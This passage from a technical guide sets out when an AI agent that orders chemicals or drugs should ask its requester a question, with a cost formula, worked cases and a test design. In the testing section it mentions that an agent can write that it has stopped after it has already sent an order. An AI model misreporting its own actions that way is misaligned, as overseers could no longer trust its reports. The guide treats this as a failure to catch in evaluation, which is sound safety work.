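3. Collect the attributes that define that kind of substance, such as the solvent for an extract or the average molecular weight for a polymer. Search the protocol, the label and past orders before asking anyone.
4. Record where each attribute came from. If a language model supplied it from memory, mark it as a guess.
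5. Compare the remaining candidates and keep only the differences that would change the order, the dose or the conclusion.
6. Show the requester those differences beside the original wording, with no option selected in advance.
7. Until the requester answers, let the agent search and prepare drafts, but block the tools that send orders or change records.
8. Pass on the original wording, the answer and the sources together with any code.

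Showing only the relevant differences keeps the question short. Asking "PEG 400, which is liquid, or PEG 3350, which is solid?" makes the requester choose, while they can quickly say yes to "Is this record correct?" Keeping the request's original wording also preserves conditions that a code omits, such as "Stockholm Convention" in the request about HBCD.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking pays when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of the question:

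*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, *L* is the harm from an error, and *c* is the burden of asking. Dividing *pL* > *c* by *p* and *c* gives *L* ÷ *c* > 1 ÷ *p*, so for a given *p*, only the ratio of *L* to *c* matters.

In the ChemInsight test by Hu and colleagues, the best model wrote the correct structure for a common name 56.6% of the time, an error rate of about 43%. At that rate, asking a question is worthwhile if an error would be at least 2.3 times as bad as the interruption (1 ÷ 0.434). At an error rate of 1%, the error would have to be 100 times as bad. If a question takes a chemist two minutes, asking is therefore worthwhile when an error would waste at least about five minutes in the first case and 200 minutes in the second.

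The formula assumes that the answer always reveals the error. If the requester notices only 90% of errors, the thresholds rise to about 2.6 and 111.

An invented example helps compare the other policies. Suppose a wrong chemical wastes 500 minutes of laboratory time. Asking a question takes five minutes and prevents 90% of errors, while a warning takes half a minute and prevents 10%. If the agent refuses, the chemist spends 30 minutes placing the order correctly herself. The table gives the expected loss in minutes.

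| Policy | Error rate of 43% | Error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed on the fallback | 215 | 5 |
| Proceed with a warning | 194 | 5 |
| Ask | 26.5 | 5.5 |
| Refuse | 30 | 30 |

At the higher error rate, asking and refusing are far better than proceeding. At the lower rate, asking is slightly worse than proceeding, and refusing wastes the most time. The table omits reversible steps because they mostly postpone the choice.

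A benchmark average such as 43% is only a rough guide to any one request, because it comes from a few dozen questions and doesn't show how much error rates vary between names. If a model had an error rate of 5% on half of the names and 81% on the other half, its average would be 43%, but the thresholds would be 20 for the first group and about 1.2 for the second. Names missing from a registry tend to be unfamiliar, so they probably belong in the second group. However, some wrong structures match no record, which gives the agent a reason to stop before the error does any damage. The average doesn't apply to a plant extract, because no single structure would be right.

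The formula also treats each question separately, so it leaves out the attention a question takes from later ones. Because an error in a drug order can be fatal, almost any value of *p* seems to justify a one-minute question. But if the agent asked about every order, staff would soon give approval without reading the questions, and they would notice a smaller share of the errors.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small model to make a similar trade-off for agents in general. It scores each possible action as

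chance of success − *λ* × cost of interaction − *η* × chance of a critical error

where *λ* and *η* set how heavily the two penalties count, and a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The possible actions are to ask, search, act reversibly or commit to something irreversible. To get training data, the team copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted action from each copy.

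On average, critical errors followed in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs, whichever type of action the agent took first. These averages cover different sets of decisions, so they don't show which action is safest. The agent carried on as usual after its first action, and starting with a question didn't prevent later errors. This supports keeping the block in place until the requester has answered.

### A plant extract

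Suppose a researcher writes, "Buy 500 g of ginkgo leaf extract for the memory study." The lookup finds a general record for ginkgo leaf extract and returns "coarse". The request gives the species and plant part but not the solvent, extraction ratio or limits on marker compounds.

The agent finds these in the study protocol, which specifies 60% acetone and a ratio of 35–67 to 1. One supplier's product matches on every point. Another is cheaper and has the right flavonoid content, but its manufacturer extracts the leaves with ethanol.

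If the matching product is in stock, the agent prepares the order without asking the user any questions. It includes the supplier's product code and the full description, and requests the certificate of analysis for the batch. If only the ethanol extract is available, the agent should ask, "The protocol specifies acetone, but the available product uses ethanol. Is that acceptable?"

### A biosimilar

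A nurse writes, "Order trastuzumab for Thursday's infusion clinic." The name maps to one UNII, which identifies the substance but not the product, so the result is not very specific for an order.

A program can narrow the choice before the agent asks anyone a question. If a request mentions a trastuzumab infusion, the program can exclude Kadcyla and Enhertu because their UNIIs differ from trastuzumab's. It can also exclude Herceptin Hylecta, which is injected under the skin rather than infused. That leaves Herceptin and its biosimilars.

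If the hospital has a written rule about which product to buy, the agent should follow it. Otherwise, it should ask the pharmacist whether to buy any trastuzumab infusion or the product each patient had last time. The pharmacist can make the answer a standing rule so that the agent doesn't have to ask again. The agent still has to check each patient's order against that rule, because a doctor may have specified one brand.

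A drafted order can be reversed only until the infusion is given, so the software should check the product again when a nurse scans the vial.

### A polymer without its grade

When asked for "500 g PEG for the coating test", the agent searches the laboratory's files. The written procedure uses flakes, which rules out PEG 400, a liquid. Past orders include two solids, PEG 3350 and PEG 4000.

If the two options are equally likely, a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, so asking is worthwhile when an error would cause more than twice as much trouble as the question. Repeating a failed coating test would be far more trouble than that, so the agent asks which average molecular weight the chemist wants and mentions that the procedure calls for a solid.

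The agent should not preselect 3350 just because it was the latest order, since a busy chemist might confirm it without thinking. If she doesn't know which grade she needs, the agent can get prices for both while she finds out.

If the coating involves a reaction at the chain ends, the agent also needs to know the end groups. It may be able to infer them if the procedure names the reaction.

### A new molecule in a file

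Suppose a chemist attaches an SD file and writes, "Have 5 g of this made." An SD file is a text file that lists the atoms and bonds of one or more molecules. Baskaran and colleagues note that a line of four dollar signs separates the entries. The agent should count the entries before ordering, because software that reads only the first one could order the wrong compound.

If there is one entry, chemistry software calculates its InChI, InChIKey and formula, and a search for the InChIKey returns "none". This result is expected for a compound that the chemist says is new, and it is not a reason to refuse. If the structure is confidential, the agent should search only the company's own database until the chemist allows an outside search.

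Converting the file to SMILES or InChI can lose information. According to Martin and colleagues, neither can represent a wavy bond, which chemists draw at a stereocentre whose arrangement is unknown or mixed. The agent should therefore keep the original file and send it with the InChI.

In the registration system that Martin and colleagues built, the software redraws a structure to fit the company's rules, then shows the chemist the new version on the form to accept or reject. An agent could display the structure in the same way, with the formula and a note about any unspecified stereocentre. If the chemist has measured the compound's molecular weight, a program can also compare that with the file.

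The chemist can look at the drawing in about a minute. If a wrong synthesis would waste ten eight-hour working days, or 4,800 minutes, asking her to look saves time on average at any error rate above about 0.02%. If she wanted only a quick estimate of solubility from the same file, the agent might not need to ask, because she could repeat the calculation in seconds.

### How to test the whole safeguard

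A test should measure which substance the agent finally orders or records, because the agent can look up the right substance and then ignore the result in a later step. *AgentAbstain* is a good example to follow. It has tools that look up information, tools that verify a condition, and tools that commit a change. A program checks the log for committed actions, and a language model judges the written reply. Both checks are necessary because an agent can write that it has stopped after it has already sent the order.

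Its paired design would also work for substances. Each pair would differ in one detail.

| Kind of case | The agent should act | The agent should stop or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Plant extract | A matching product is available | Only a product with a different solvent is available |
| Biosimilar | The order names Ogivri | The order says "trastuzumab", and the hospital has no rule |
| Polymer | "PEG 3350" | "PEG", with several grades on sale |
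| New molecule | The file contains one structure | The file contains two structures |
| Name confusion | Escitalopram is in the registry | Its entry is missing, but citalopram's remains |

In *AgentAbstain*, an agent that always acted or always asked would fail every pair. An agent that chose at random without reading the task would get at most 25% of pairs right on average.

The last kind of case needs a copy of the registry with some drugs deleted, including their synonyms and codes as well as their main records. When Chandradevan and colleagues deleted the Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, they also removed any other passage containing an answer. Their tool still returned the usual number of passages, so that a shorter list couldn't reveal the deletion. Specialists in each kind of substance should write the correct answers, because whether a difference matters depends on the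 purpose of the request.

Running four versions of the agent would show which parts of the safeguard help:

- with no identifier check
- with a lookup that returns bare codes
- with typed results
- with typed results and a program that blocks unsafe actions

For each version, the developers should report how often the agent chose the wrong substance, how often it asked unnecessary questions, and how many legitimate requests it completed. They should also record whether its questions mentioned the difference that mattered. For example, asking for the supplier's address wouldn't help someone choose between two grades of PEG.

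If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent test runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take 300 runs without an error, and another 300 for each kind of substance that needs its own error rate.

The simulated requesters in these runs don't get tired of the agent's questions, as people might. A second test should put the questions to pharmacists and chemists during ordinary work, with known errors in a few of them. The errors must be as rare as they would be in practice, because frequent errors would keep people unusually alert. Comparing the share of errors caught in the first week with the share caught in later weeks would show whether people had started to approve the questions without reading them.
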